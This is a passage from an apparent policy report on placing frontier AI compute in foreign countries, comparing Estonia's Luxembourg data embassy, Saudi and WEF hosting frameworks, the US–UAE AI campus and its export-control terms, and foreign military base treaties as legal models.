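The closest working model of neutral hosting is the data embassy, a set of servers that one state keeps in another under legal protection based on an embassy's. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) bars the host's officials from entering an embassy without the consent of the head of mission. The host must also protect the building, and may not search or requisition it or the property inside. The building remains on the host's territory and the host's law applies there, but the host cannot send anyone in to enforce it without that consent.

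The Convention protects premises that a diplomatic mission uses for its work, which may not include a room full of servers. Laura Kask, who worked on the project, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that "Estonia didn't want to be the first to go to court" over the question. Estonia, which had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed a separate treaty with Luxembourg on June 20, 2017. The treaty's text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill by which Luxembourg's parliament approved it.

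Luxembourg provides the room in working condition and Estonia pays rent (Article 2). Under Article 3 the room is inviolable, and no Luxembourg official, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter without approval from Estonia's representative. The treaty presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective measures. The Vienna Convention has no such exception. Luxembourg must guard the room as well as it guards its own (Article 4).

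Luxembourg's law enforcement powers do not extend into Estonia's room either. Estonia's equipment has immunity from "every form of legal process" (Article 5), and its data count as state archives, which nobody in Luxembourg may search or seize (Article 6). A Luxembourg prosecutor who wanted a file would have to ask Estonia for it. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them. Article 7 forbids using the room in ways incompatible with the treaty's purpose of hosting data and information systems, so Estonia would need a new agreement to train a frontier model there.

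Estonia or Luxembourg can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice (Article 10). Luxembourg may then hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorized representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, as might happen if Estonia were occupied, it must keep them as safe as its own archives until a lawful representative appears.

The treaty transfers no territory, although Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction". Under Article 8, international and EU law govern the agreement itself, supplemented by Luxembourg law. Luxembourg's government also told its parliament that the site is not an embassy and that the treaty gives individuals no immunity. Luxembourg's police could therefore arrest an Estonian technician just outside it.

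Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg works well for the backup copies of ten state datasets that Estonia keeps there, according to e-Estonia (2020). If Luxembourg seized the room, Estonia would still have the originals. The same terms would give much less protection to a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Term in the 2017 treaty | Effect for Estonia's data | Effect for a frontier cluster |
|---|---|---|
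| No entry without consent | Keeps the host away from the files | Also keeps the host from checking for military or forbidden work |
| Encryption | Protects nearly everything of value | Protects the models, but a thief can wipe the chips and reuse them |
| 24 months' notice | Ample time to make another copy | Two-fifths of a chip's five-year life |
| Handover at the end | A few racks of equipment | About 12,500 servers, weighing some 1,600 tonnes |

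The ban on entry also conflicts with the law of neutrality, which requires the host to prevent military use of its territory during a war. The host cannot check for such use inside a building it has promised not to enter, so a treaty on compute would need to assign inspections to another party.

### The Saudi draft and the Forum's framework

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until May 14. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). The draft proposes three kinds of site. A private hub operates exclusively under the law of the guest country. In an extended hub, an operator hosts work for itself or its users under the guest country's law. In a virtual hub, a service provider hosts foreign customers' work, and each customer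 chooses the state whose law governs that work. Bahrain has had a simpler arrangement since 2018, which lets foreign states apply their own law to approved cloud services inside the country.

If an agreement ends, the guest country would have 120 days to retrieve its data, EnterpriseAM reported when the draft came out. That is ample time to retrieve data, and also enough for an owner to fly out its chips, since the servers of the imaginary cluster would fill about fifteen large cargo planes. But if the owner had to build a new site for them, the chips would sit in a warehouse for most of two years, going by construction times in the Emirates.

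The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a general framework for digital embassies in May 2026. It lists five subjects for governments to settle: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. Some of its advice would suit a compute treaty. The host's requests for access would be logged so that an independent body, such as a joint commission, could review them, and the guest would rehearse moving its work elsewhere. The host could not take back capacity indefinitely when its own demand rose. The framework is not binding and deals mainly with keeping data confidential and services running. Negotiators would still have to decide who may replace worn-out chips and whether inspectors may see what the chips are doing.

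Governments are interested in hosting for different reasons. *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel promoted his country's neutrality and stability and called for a "Vienna Convention" for digital embassies. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promoted his country's energy, water and fast approvals. Cathy Li of the World Economic Forum pointed out that many governments have already decided to keep training at home and allow only finished models to run abroad. Neutral hosts would then receive the work that least needs monitoring under an agreement on frontier training.

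### What the host could do without anybody's help

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states may gain "structural leverage" that owners would find hard to undo because moving is expensive. The strength of that leverage varies considerably by instrument.

| What the host controls | How soon the owner feels it | What limits the host |
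|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Within days, when backup fuel runs out | Lost sales; an on-site power plant, if fuel can reach it |
| Water | Within days, at sites with evaporative cooling | Dry cooling, which uses more electricity |
| Networks | At once for online customers, much later for a training run | Several cables, and satellite links |
| Visas | Over months, as faults pile up | Long-term permits and local technicians |
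| Tax | At the next budget | Fixed-tax clauses and arbitration |
| Import and export permits | When the owner replaces or removes chips | A right of removal; the anger of suppliers |
| Seizure | At once | Hardware locks, frozen assets, lost investment |

Of the services a host state could cut off, electricity has the largest gap between what the owner would lose and what the host would lose. Chips worth $3 billion that last five years lose about $1.6 million in value every day, whether or not they run. If the whole site uses 100 megawatts and pays $70 a megawatt-hour, the host's utility earns about $170,000 a day from it. A shutdown would cost the owner roughly ten times what it would cost the utility. Water matters less because the owner can design the site to use very little.

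A host state can reduce a facility's capacity by denying visas to the engineers who repair it. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. A larger cluster would break down more often, and without repairs its owner would lose capacity week by week. The Estonian treaty guarantees access for an authorized representative but gives technicians no special status.

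Arbitration does little to restrain a determined host. In 2014 a tribunal awarded the former owners of the oil company Yukos $50 billion, after finding that Russia had used tax claims to destroy the company. Russia has refused to pay. Arbitration works better against a government that wants to keep borrowing and attracting investors, which is one reason to choose a rich host with a large financial sector.

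Such hosts also want to protect their reputations, but their neutrality can override that concern. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine, because Swiss law barred exports to a country at war. Germany responded by starting production at home. Swiss export officials could hold up chips on similar grounds if the chips' owner were at war. A neutral state can also impose economic sanctions. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions within days of Russia's invasion and had frozen about 7.5 billion francs of Russian assets by April 2022.

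Spare capacity elsewhere is probably the best protection, because a threat to a site the owner can do without has little force. An owner that split its chips evenly among three hosts and ran each site at two-thirds of capacity could lose one site and maintain its output by running the other two at full capacity. It would have to buy 50 percent more chips than it needed, an extra $1.5 billion for a cluster like the Norwegian one.

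### The hard cases

Suppose the Japanese company's 100,000 chips were in Switzerland under terms copied from the Estonian treaty, and Swiss soldiers seized them. Japan could demand arbitration. Each side would have two months to name an arbitrator, and only after three months could Japan ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint a missing one. Arbitration would therefore come too late to stop a training run of a few weeks, so Japan would depend on locks in the hardware and on the harm the seizure would do to Switzerland's other business.

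Neutral hosting is most useful when the owner bars the inspectors, because the host can cut the power. Swiss police could not enter the hall, but the grid operator could disconnect the site at a substation outside it, and the backup generators would run out of fuel within days. The difficulty is political. Neutrality law imposes no duty to enforce an AI treaty in peacetime, and a small state would hesitate to cut power to a large state's facility. The hosting agreement could make disconnection automatic when the inspectorate certifies that it has lost access. The owner would then have less reason to punish the host, which would be carrying out an obligation.

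Neutrality may not protect a host state in a war. Germany invaded neutral Norway in April 1940, partly to protect shipments of Swedish iron ore through the port of Narvik. Britain had mined Norwegian waters the day before. A large compute cluster could likewise make a small country worth invading. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of compute. The Estonian treaty sets out what happens if the owner's government is lost, but not if the host's is.

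### Who gains

Neutral hosting could reduce the share of compute located in the United States, but only on a very large scale. Cutting that share from about 75 percent to 50 would require neutral states to house about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, or 43 clusters the size of the Norwegian one. The chips alone would draw 3 gigawatts, about a third of the average output of Switzerland's power stations. American companies would own as much compute as before, and American export rules would still apply to the hardware.

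The effect on breakout could be larger than these shares suggest. The host would control the power supply and the owner would hold the passwords, so each could stop the other if they were independent.

Many likely hosts depend on a stronger state for protection or chips. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, reports that data embassies under the Saudi law could give the United States control over computing power in the kingdom and keep it away from China. Washington has already made Saudi access to Nvidia chips conditional on avoiding Chinese AI technology. An American cluster there would count as Saudi by location, but Washington would have leverage over both its owner and its host. China would have little reason to accept the site as neutral, and even less to send its own chips there.

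## The US–UAE AI campus: frontier compute under foreign security conditions

No government has yet agreed to house a rival's frontier compute, but the United States and the United Arab Emirates have spent more than two years working out the terms for placing American AI chips in Abu Dhabi. The UAE is not a neutral host, since American troops use an air base there and its government has promised to cut its AI ties with China. The case is still useful because the owners and the host actually negotiated terms, and because a war reached the host while they were doing so.

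### The plan of May 2025

President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the Emirati president, unveiled the project on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover ten square miles and hold 5 gigawatts of data centers, more than any other site outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build it and run it with several American companies. The governments reserved the computing power for American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments promised tighter checks on customers. A White House fact sheet added that the UAE would align its national security rules with Washington's and pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those it was getting.

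Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. He therefore has a say over both the company building the campus and the site's security.

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the campus. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes it as a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The partners have put its cost at $30 billion and expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. The campus's other four gigawatts are still only planned.

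Who will own the chips is harder to say, since the US government now allows both G42 and its American partners to receive them. The number of chips can be estimated from the power supply. A cabinet of 72 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips before allowing for cooling. Each chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. The first 200 megawatts would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, and the full gigawatt about 1.25 million, more than twelve times the imaginary cluster in Norway.

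### Waiting for licenses

American conditions on G42 predate the campus. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, G42 signed a binding agreement on security practices that the US and UAE governments had helped shape. Microsoft's president joined its board, and G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the chip sales announced in May had stalled because officials feared that the chips would reach China. According to Bloomberg, the Commerce Department issued the first licenses in October, for American companies' projects in the UAE, after the Emiratis set out matching investments in the United States. In November, the department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 90,000 H100-equivalents, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. It gave Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed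 AI company, the same allowance.

Thirty-five thousand chips would fill about a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts. Washington announced the campus all at once but released the chips in portions. Each portion gave it another chance to ask for concessions, which a host that has already started building is poorly placed to refuse.

### The strikes on Gulf data centers

American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. EnterpriseAM reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because it had helped provide intelligence to the American military. If so, the site may have been a lawful target, but a belligerent can easily make that claim, true or not, about a building whose contents outsiders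 cannot see.

The damage has lasted. Amazon divides its data centers in a region into separate zones so that customers can keep copies in more than one. In September it told customers that it could not restore data and resources they had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. Larger customers could move their work to Amazon's sites elsewhere. Jesse Marks, a consultant on the region, told EnterpriseAM that a government running its own servers for banking or public services has no such network to move to.

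In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its location. The location was not publicly known, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked by Iran during the war. The base gives the data center some protection but also makes an attack nearby more likely. The UAE became a target because of its alliance with the United States, not a dispute with Iran over computing, and that alliance is also why Washington trusts it with the chips.

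An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped" and that the first 200 megawatts were nearly finished (*¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*).

### What the July 2026 rule changed

In July the Commerce Department rewarded the UAE with more favorable treatment under American export rules. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Federal Register notice, credits the country with advancing American interests in the campaign against Iran. The department removed the UAE from two lists of countries of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, the group for Washington's closest partners.

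The change mainly gave the UAE access to more license exceptions and left the underlying license requirements in place, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), though press coverage described it as making military goods and advanced chips license-free for the UAE. BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, had been enforcing its AI chip license requirement only for certain groups of countries, including those on the missile list. Taking the UAE off that list would have freed every importer in the country from the requirement, so BIS deliberately wrote the UAE back in by name and then exempted particular recipients.

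| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under the lighter procedure for close partners | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
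| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | No | No | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. The Emirati army can therefore import advanced chips indefinitely without a license, but a company that wanted to run those chips for the army would apparently need one. Anyone else can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

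The list sets no quantities, so G42, which had permission for 35,000 chips the previous November, may now import as many as it can buy until April 6. But it must still obey the rules on what chips are used for, including BIS's November limit on serving Chinese customers. Holland & Knight explain that this rule treats separate sites as one data center if a network lets them work as a single pool, and that a supplier must obtain information about the data center's customer checks. If the data center's operator will not provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

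The UAE is now worse placed in one respect than countries with a lower status. An American company outside the list of eight, such as CoreWeave, would need a license to install chips in Abu Dhabi but not in Malaysia, where the November exemption for American companies applies.

### The April deadline

BIS wrote in its explanation of the July rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval like anyone else if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. It did not define a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition. Incorporating in Delaware might satisfy the condition, or Washington might want a majority American owner. Bloomberg reported in September that G42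 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

The condition appears only in the explanation. The regulation itself ends the approval on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS would need to act before then even if G42 had its headquarters in Texas. G42's chip supply would depend on the goodwill of the American government wherever it put its headquarters.

Becoming a US company would also weaken G42's pitch to governments in the Middle East and Africa, which it offers "sovereign AI", meaning computing that stays under their own jurisdiction. G42 would have to hand over customers' data in response to American warrants under the CLOUD Act. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University and scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the pitch. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University,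 expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's present status without restructuring the company.

Washington may have wanted only a checkpoint in case chips reached China. It may also want leverage in a wider economic relationship that includes an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, or a stake in G42 like the one the administration has taken in Intel. The text of the rule is consistent with all three motives. Whatever the motive, a host has to plan a data center that will operate for decades around a permission that lasts 270 days.

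### Splitting the campus

By September the Emiratis were rethinking the design. Four people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would continue near the air base, with added protection from air attack. Officials were considering underground halls, interceptors for drones and missiles, and sites inside the northeastern mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the project's details under review.

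In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that Iran could target AI facilities across the region if fighting resumed.

Dispersal raises costs and reduces computing performance. The National points out that each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Dispersal also conflicts with the consolidation that Scher and colleagues want, since a government expecting missiles would rather have many small sites under several meters of rock. A treaty could allow for this by requiring the host to declare every site, but inspections would then need more staff and access to places built to keep visitors out.

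Moving military work into the mountains would probably make the civilian sites safer, since an attacker would have a weaker legal case for hitting a building that served only hospitals and banks. This would depend on military and civilian work actually being separate, and on the attacker believing it.

### Who has leverage over whom

American leverage comes mostly from the UAE's continuing need for new chips. No rival matches Nvidia's best chips for training, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approval. The UAE would find it hard to turn to Huawei because it has agreed to cut its AI ties with China. But if G42's approval lapsed in April, its installed chips would keep working. The loss would grow over the following years as they wore out and competitors bought faster ones.

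Washington could act faster through the campus's operators and their software. OpenAI could withdraw its models from Stargate UAE in an afternoon, and the Commerce Department has shown it will order a company to cut off access, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic block foreign users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. If OpenAI withdrew its models, those agencies would lose them even though the chips nearby still worked. They could switch to a model that anyone can download, if they had prepared for it.

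The UAE's leverage comes from its control of the site. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, so they can build quickly, but the state could also cut off the supply quickly. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, including 3 in data centers. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost 9 terawatt-hours a year and the whole campus about 44, a quarter of current national consumption. The UAE is adding a $6.1 billion solar and battery project and a gas plant, each of about a gigawatt, but only the gas plant is specifically for data centers.

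Cutting the power would hurt the UAE more than it would hurt an ordinary host, because G42 leads the project and Emirati money is in it. Norway has no such stake in the running example of a Japanese cluster there. But a host that owns part of the facility also has more of its own engineers inside. Core42 already runs large clusters, so if the Emirati government seized Stargate UAE, it could probably get the machines working much faster than Norway could if it seized the Japanese cluster.

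The UAE also has influence in the United States. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own parts of G42 and would suffer if it lost its chips. The war has made the American bases more valuable to Washington. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders cannot see how these matters are linked.

In a dispute lasting a few weeks, the UAE would probably have more leverage, because it could shut down the machines while Washington could only withhold the software and the next delivery. Over several years, the advantage would shift to the United States. Saudi Arabia has less leverage on either timescale. Park told EnterpriseAM that Riyadh holds only a license, which Washington can revoke for a specific product or user, while the UAE has a standing status in the regulations.

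### What American officials can check

No international body inspects the campus, and no agreement gives any third country the right to visit. The United States relies on an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to catch smuggling. If the host cooperates, the officer can check that chips are at their documented locations, but that check doesn't show whether anyone has used them for a forbidden training run.

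The operators, OpenAI and Oracle, are the better source. They will know which accounts use the machines and how heavily, and the US government can question them in the United States without asking Abu Dhabi. This works because the US has jurisdiction over the companies running the site. China has no company there to question, and it would hardly accept American corporate records as proof that an American laboratory was obeying a limit.

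BIS can also get answers from a data center it has no power to enter, because a data center that refuses to answer loses its suppliers. An international inspectorate could do the same only if the countries that make the chips agreed to stop sales at its request. At present the US government alone decides whether to stop sales, and it also uses that power to pursue trade and investment.

### What the law protects

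The campus stands on Emirati territory, and nothing the two governments have announced gives it the inviolability that Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg has. They described a "framework" for cooperation, which is looser than a treaty. Emirati police could enter with an ordinary order under Emirati law. The United States and the UAE have no investment treaty in force, so an American company that lost its chips would have to rely on arbitration clauses in its own contracts. In practice, the company is protected because the UAE wants American air defenses and more shipments of chips.

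The models may be the most valuable things in the building. The AI Diffusion rule included an export control on the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced models, but BIS did not enforce it and, as Holland & Knight report, removed it in November. A laboratory can now decide largely for itself whether to store its best model in a country whose technicians could reach the servers. The customer checks that both governments promised in 2025 cover who may rent the chips, not who could access the weights.

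### Whose compute it would be

The campus would spread compute geographically without reducing American power over it by much. Stargate UAE's 1.25 million H100-equivalents would be about 7 percent of the world's compute by Stanford HAI's count, and the full 5-gigawatt campus would be more than a third. Those shares will shrink long before the whole campus is built, because everyone else is building too. The credit rating agency S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia together to add 2 to 3 gigawatts by 2030, less than 2 percent of the world's data center power, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026). S&P expects the United States and Canada to add 70 percent of new capacity.

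By S&P's figures, even the full campus would have under 5 percent of the world's data center power in 2030, but that share is a poor guide to what one cluster can do. At half speed, the first 200 megawatts could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about nine days, and Stargate UAE could do so in under two. Either the UAE or the United States could try such a run, but each would need the other's cooperation, because the UAE has the soldiers and the power supply while the Americans have the passwords and the models. This division protects the two countries from each other better than it protects anyone else, since they are allies and could agree to do the run together.

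### Whether the United States should build there

Supporters of building in the Gulf point first to electricity. Projects totaling 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and the wait can last years. The Carnegie study cited earlier put the time from approval to running chips in the UAE at 22 months. Building there also costs less, at about $11 million a megawatt against $13 million in North America, which would save some $10 billion on 5 gigawatts. Security consultants estimate that advanced protection adds up to 5 percent to construction costs, or about half a million dollars a megawatt, which is a quarter of the saving. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, which is very little on this scale. Interceptor missiles and halls inside mountains would probably cost much more.

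Whether this helps the United States depends on which input is scarce. If American companies have chips they lack the power to run, a data center in Abu Dhabi adds to the compute they own. If chips are the bottleneck, each one sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for a site in Texas. Chips were the constraint for most of the AI boom, but electricity increasingly is now, so the argument for the Gulf is stronger than it was when the two presidents announced the campus. It could weaken again if American utilities catch up.

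Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees the Gulf as a lasting part of America's computing network, serving regions that data centers in the United States cannot reach well. The Commerce Department made a similar case in 2025, noting that nearly half the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE. Being close to users is a reason to run finished models in the UAE, but not to train frontier models there. A foreign host could do the most damage during training.

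Soliman also expects the partnership to survive a change of power in Washington because of "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. The Brookings analysis cited earlier treats this lock-in as a danger, since an owner that cannot afford to leave has to tolerate more from its host. Both are probably right that the lock-in exists, but they disagree about whether the UAE will ever want to exploit it. How much the UAE needed American protection during the war is some evidence that it won't want to soon.

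On the risk from Iran, Soliman points out that Ukraine has kept building computing infrastructure under Russian attack. But Ukraine also changed its law just before the 2022 invasion so it could move government data to servers abroad. Its example supports keeping copies elsewhere at least as much as building under attack.

The remaining objections concern how Washington made the decision. MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). An Abu Dhabi company also bought 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule, and other Democrats have asked whether the payments influenced chip approvals, but this remains an allegation.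 Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says that some commentary on the rule is inaccurate and that the rule will strengthen AI security, according to Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

If the suspicion were justified, a rich host could gain leverage by paying the people who set the owner's terms, not only by threatening the power supply, as is usually assumed. Negotiators of a hosting treaty could guard against this by writing the chip allowances and renewal dates into the text, so that no single department could change them.

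## Foreign bases as a legal model

The data halls of Stargate UAE will stand on ordinary Emirati land, while the American troops at the air base nearby work under a defense agreement. States have far more experience keeping soldiers in each other's countries than keeping chips there. Their treaties on foreign bases already cover who may arrest visiting personnel, who may enter the facilities, and how long the visiting state has to withdraw.

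A foreign state can hold a site in three main ways. Under a status-of-forces agreement, the host keeps the land and the foreign state keeps some authority over its own people. Under a lease, the host keeps title but hands over most of the powers that normally go with it. Under retained sovereignty, a former ruler keeps the land when the rest of the country becomes independent.

### Status-of-forces agreements

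NATO's members signed their status of forces agreement in London in 1951, and Britain published it as *Agreement regarding the Status of Forces* (1955). It covers visiting troops, the civilians their armed services employ, and their families.

Article VII divides criminal cases according to whose law the act breaks. If an act is a crime under only one country's law, as with desertion, only that country may try it. Theft and assault usually break both countries' laws, so the treaty gives one of them the first right to prosecute. The visiting state has that right if the offense arose from official duty, or if it harmed only that state's property or security or another member of its force. The host has it in every other case. An American soldier who beat up a comrade in a Norwegian barracks would therefore face a court-martial, while one who robbed a shop in Oslo would face a Norwegian judge.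 Either government can ask the other to waive its first right, and the other must consider the request sympathetically but need not agree.

The agreement has far fewer provisions on land. Visiting units may police the camps they occupy, but no clause makes a camp inviolable like an embassy. Host law governs the use of buildings unless a contract provides otherwise. The preamble leaves the decision to send troops to separate arrangements, so the agreement gives nobody a right to be in Norway. Any member can leave the agreement with a year's notice.

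Some host countries have negotiated more authority over foreign bases. Germany's supplementary agreement, as revised in 1993, applies German law to the use of the bases and gives German officials access after notice.

### Leases at Guantánamo and Diego Garcia

The *Agreement between the United States and Cuba* (1903) leaves Cuba "ultimate sovereignty" over the land at Guantánamo Bay but gives the United States "complete jurisdiction and control" over it. The United States may use the land only for coaling or naval stations. The *Lease to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (1903), signed that July, set the rent at $2,000 a year in gold and barred commercial and industrial enterprises.

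The Guantánamo Bay lease has no expiry date. Under the *Treaty of Relations* (1934), its terms last until both governments agree to change them, and the station keeps its area unless the United States abandons it. Cuba's government has wanted the United States to leave for more than sixty years and refuses to cash the rent checks.

Complete control also has a drawback for the tenant, whose own courts may then have jurisdiction over the site. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge their detention in American courts, largely because the United States had complete control of the base. A state that held a compute site on such terms might face challenges in its own courts over what it did there.

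The newest base lease covers Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint British and American base. Britain and Mauritius signed the treaty in May 2025. Under the *Agreement concerning the Chagos Archipelago including Diego Garcia* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2025), Mauritius is sovereign over the whole archipelago and authorizes Britain to exercise Mauritius's rights on Diego Garcia for 99 years. Britain controls who and what may enter, polices the island and manages its radio spectrum. It must promptly tell Mauritius about any armed attack on a third state launched directly from the base, but it does not have to ask first.

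Mauritius can end the treaty early only if Britain fails to pay, if Britain attacks or threatens Mauritius, or if anyone attacks Mauritius from the base. Britain can contest a claim that one of these has happened before a five-member tribunal, which would take about a year even under an optional fast-track procedure. The two governments must settle nearly all other disputes by negotiation.

The Chagos treaty is not in force. Britain needs a new law to carry it out and also wants to update a 1966 agreement with Washington under which the territory "shall remain under United Kingdom sovereignty" (E-International Relations, *Will the Chagos Deal Survive?*, 2026). President Trump backed the deal, then called the leaseback "tenuous" and "no good" (The Independent, *Government to pursue Chagos deal despite Trump’s renewed opposition*). In April 2026 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that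 Trump's change of position had made it impossible to agree the update and that the bill had run out of time (Elliott, *Chagos Islands deal delayed as US opposition stalls UK legislation*).

When a member of parliament later asked whether the government would bring the bill back, it promised only further work with the United States and Mauritius, according to UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026). The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed on November 4 to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, and that Mauritius has warned it may go to court.

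A state that has not signed the treaty has been able to stall it. The United States could likewise stall most hosting agreements for compute without signing them, because its export rules cover nearly all the chips.

### Retained sovereignty in Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain kept two pieces of the island, Akrotiri and Dhekelia. Article 1 of the *Treaty Concerning The Establishment of The Republic of Cyprus* excludes them from the new state's territory and provides that they "remain under the sovereignty of the United Kingdom". They cover 254 square kilometers, about 3 percent of the island, and Britain pays no rent for them.

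About 10,000 Cypriots live in the Sovereign Base Areas alongside some 3,800 military and UK-based civilian personnel and their families, according to the areas' administration. The areas have their own police and court, and their own legislation follows Cypriot law as far as possible.

Britain stated in a declaration known as Appendix O that it does not intend to develop its Sovereign Base Areas in Cyprus for anything but military purposes or to set up colonies there, according to *The Legal Status of the Sovereign Base Areas in Cyprus*. It also intends to restrict civilian commercial and industrial enterprises unconnected with military needs. Friends of the British Overseas Territories' *Akrotiri and Dhekelia* notes that the declaration accompanied the treaty but was not part of it.

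How far the declaration binds Britain is disputed. Politis' *The Legal Status of the British “Sovereign” Base Areas (SBA’s) in Cyprus* treats it as a legal limit and cites a ruling by Cyprus's Supreme Court that Britain kept its sovereignty "subject to restrictions". The two governments have loosened the limits together, agreeing in 2014 to relax the rules on developing private property, according to Mediafax's *Cipru a început discuțiile cu Marea Britanie cu privire la bazele*, which relays a Reuters report.

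### The same terms at a data center

Suppose a local technician walks out of a foreign-owned cluster with a drive containing a trained model. The answers below come from applying the base agreements to the cluster as if it were a foreign base.

| | Status-of-forces agreement | Guantánamo lease | Diego Garcia treaty | Cyprus base areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can host police enter with a warrant? | Yes at a company's site; a military camp has its own police | No | Only through Britain, which controls access | No |
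| Who tries the technician? | The host | The United States | Mauritius has the first right | The base areas' own court |
| Whose law governs the business? | The host's | American | Mauritius's, but only as Britain agrees | The base areas', mostly modeled on Cyprus's |
| What if the host wants the land back? | A year's notice, or less | It needs American consent | It waits up to 99 years | It needs British consent |

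A status-of-forces agreement would do almost nothing for a commercial cluster. If Japan and Norway copied NATO's, it would not cover the engineers of the French company that runs the hypothetical Norwegian site, because no army employs them. Norway would try them for theft whatever their nationality. Norway would also have the first right to try a Japanese soldier guarding the site if he stole a server off duty, since the chips belong to a Japanese company and not to the Japanese state. Norwegian labor law would cover the local staff, and Norway's privacy law, which follows the EU's, would cover customers' data.

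Equipment that a visiting military force imports for its exclusive use enters duty-free and may leave freely, subject to a customs check. The Japanese company has no such right, and an uncooperative Norwegian customs office could keep its chips in the country for months. A hosting treaty could extend the right to declared chips with little burden on the host. American export rules would still apply to the chips, as they would under any of these arrangements.

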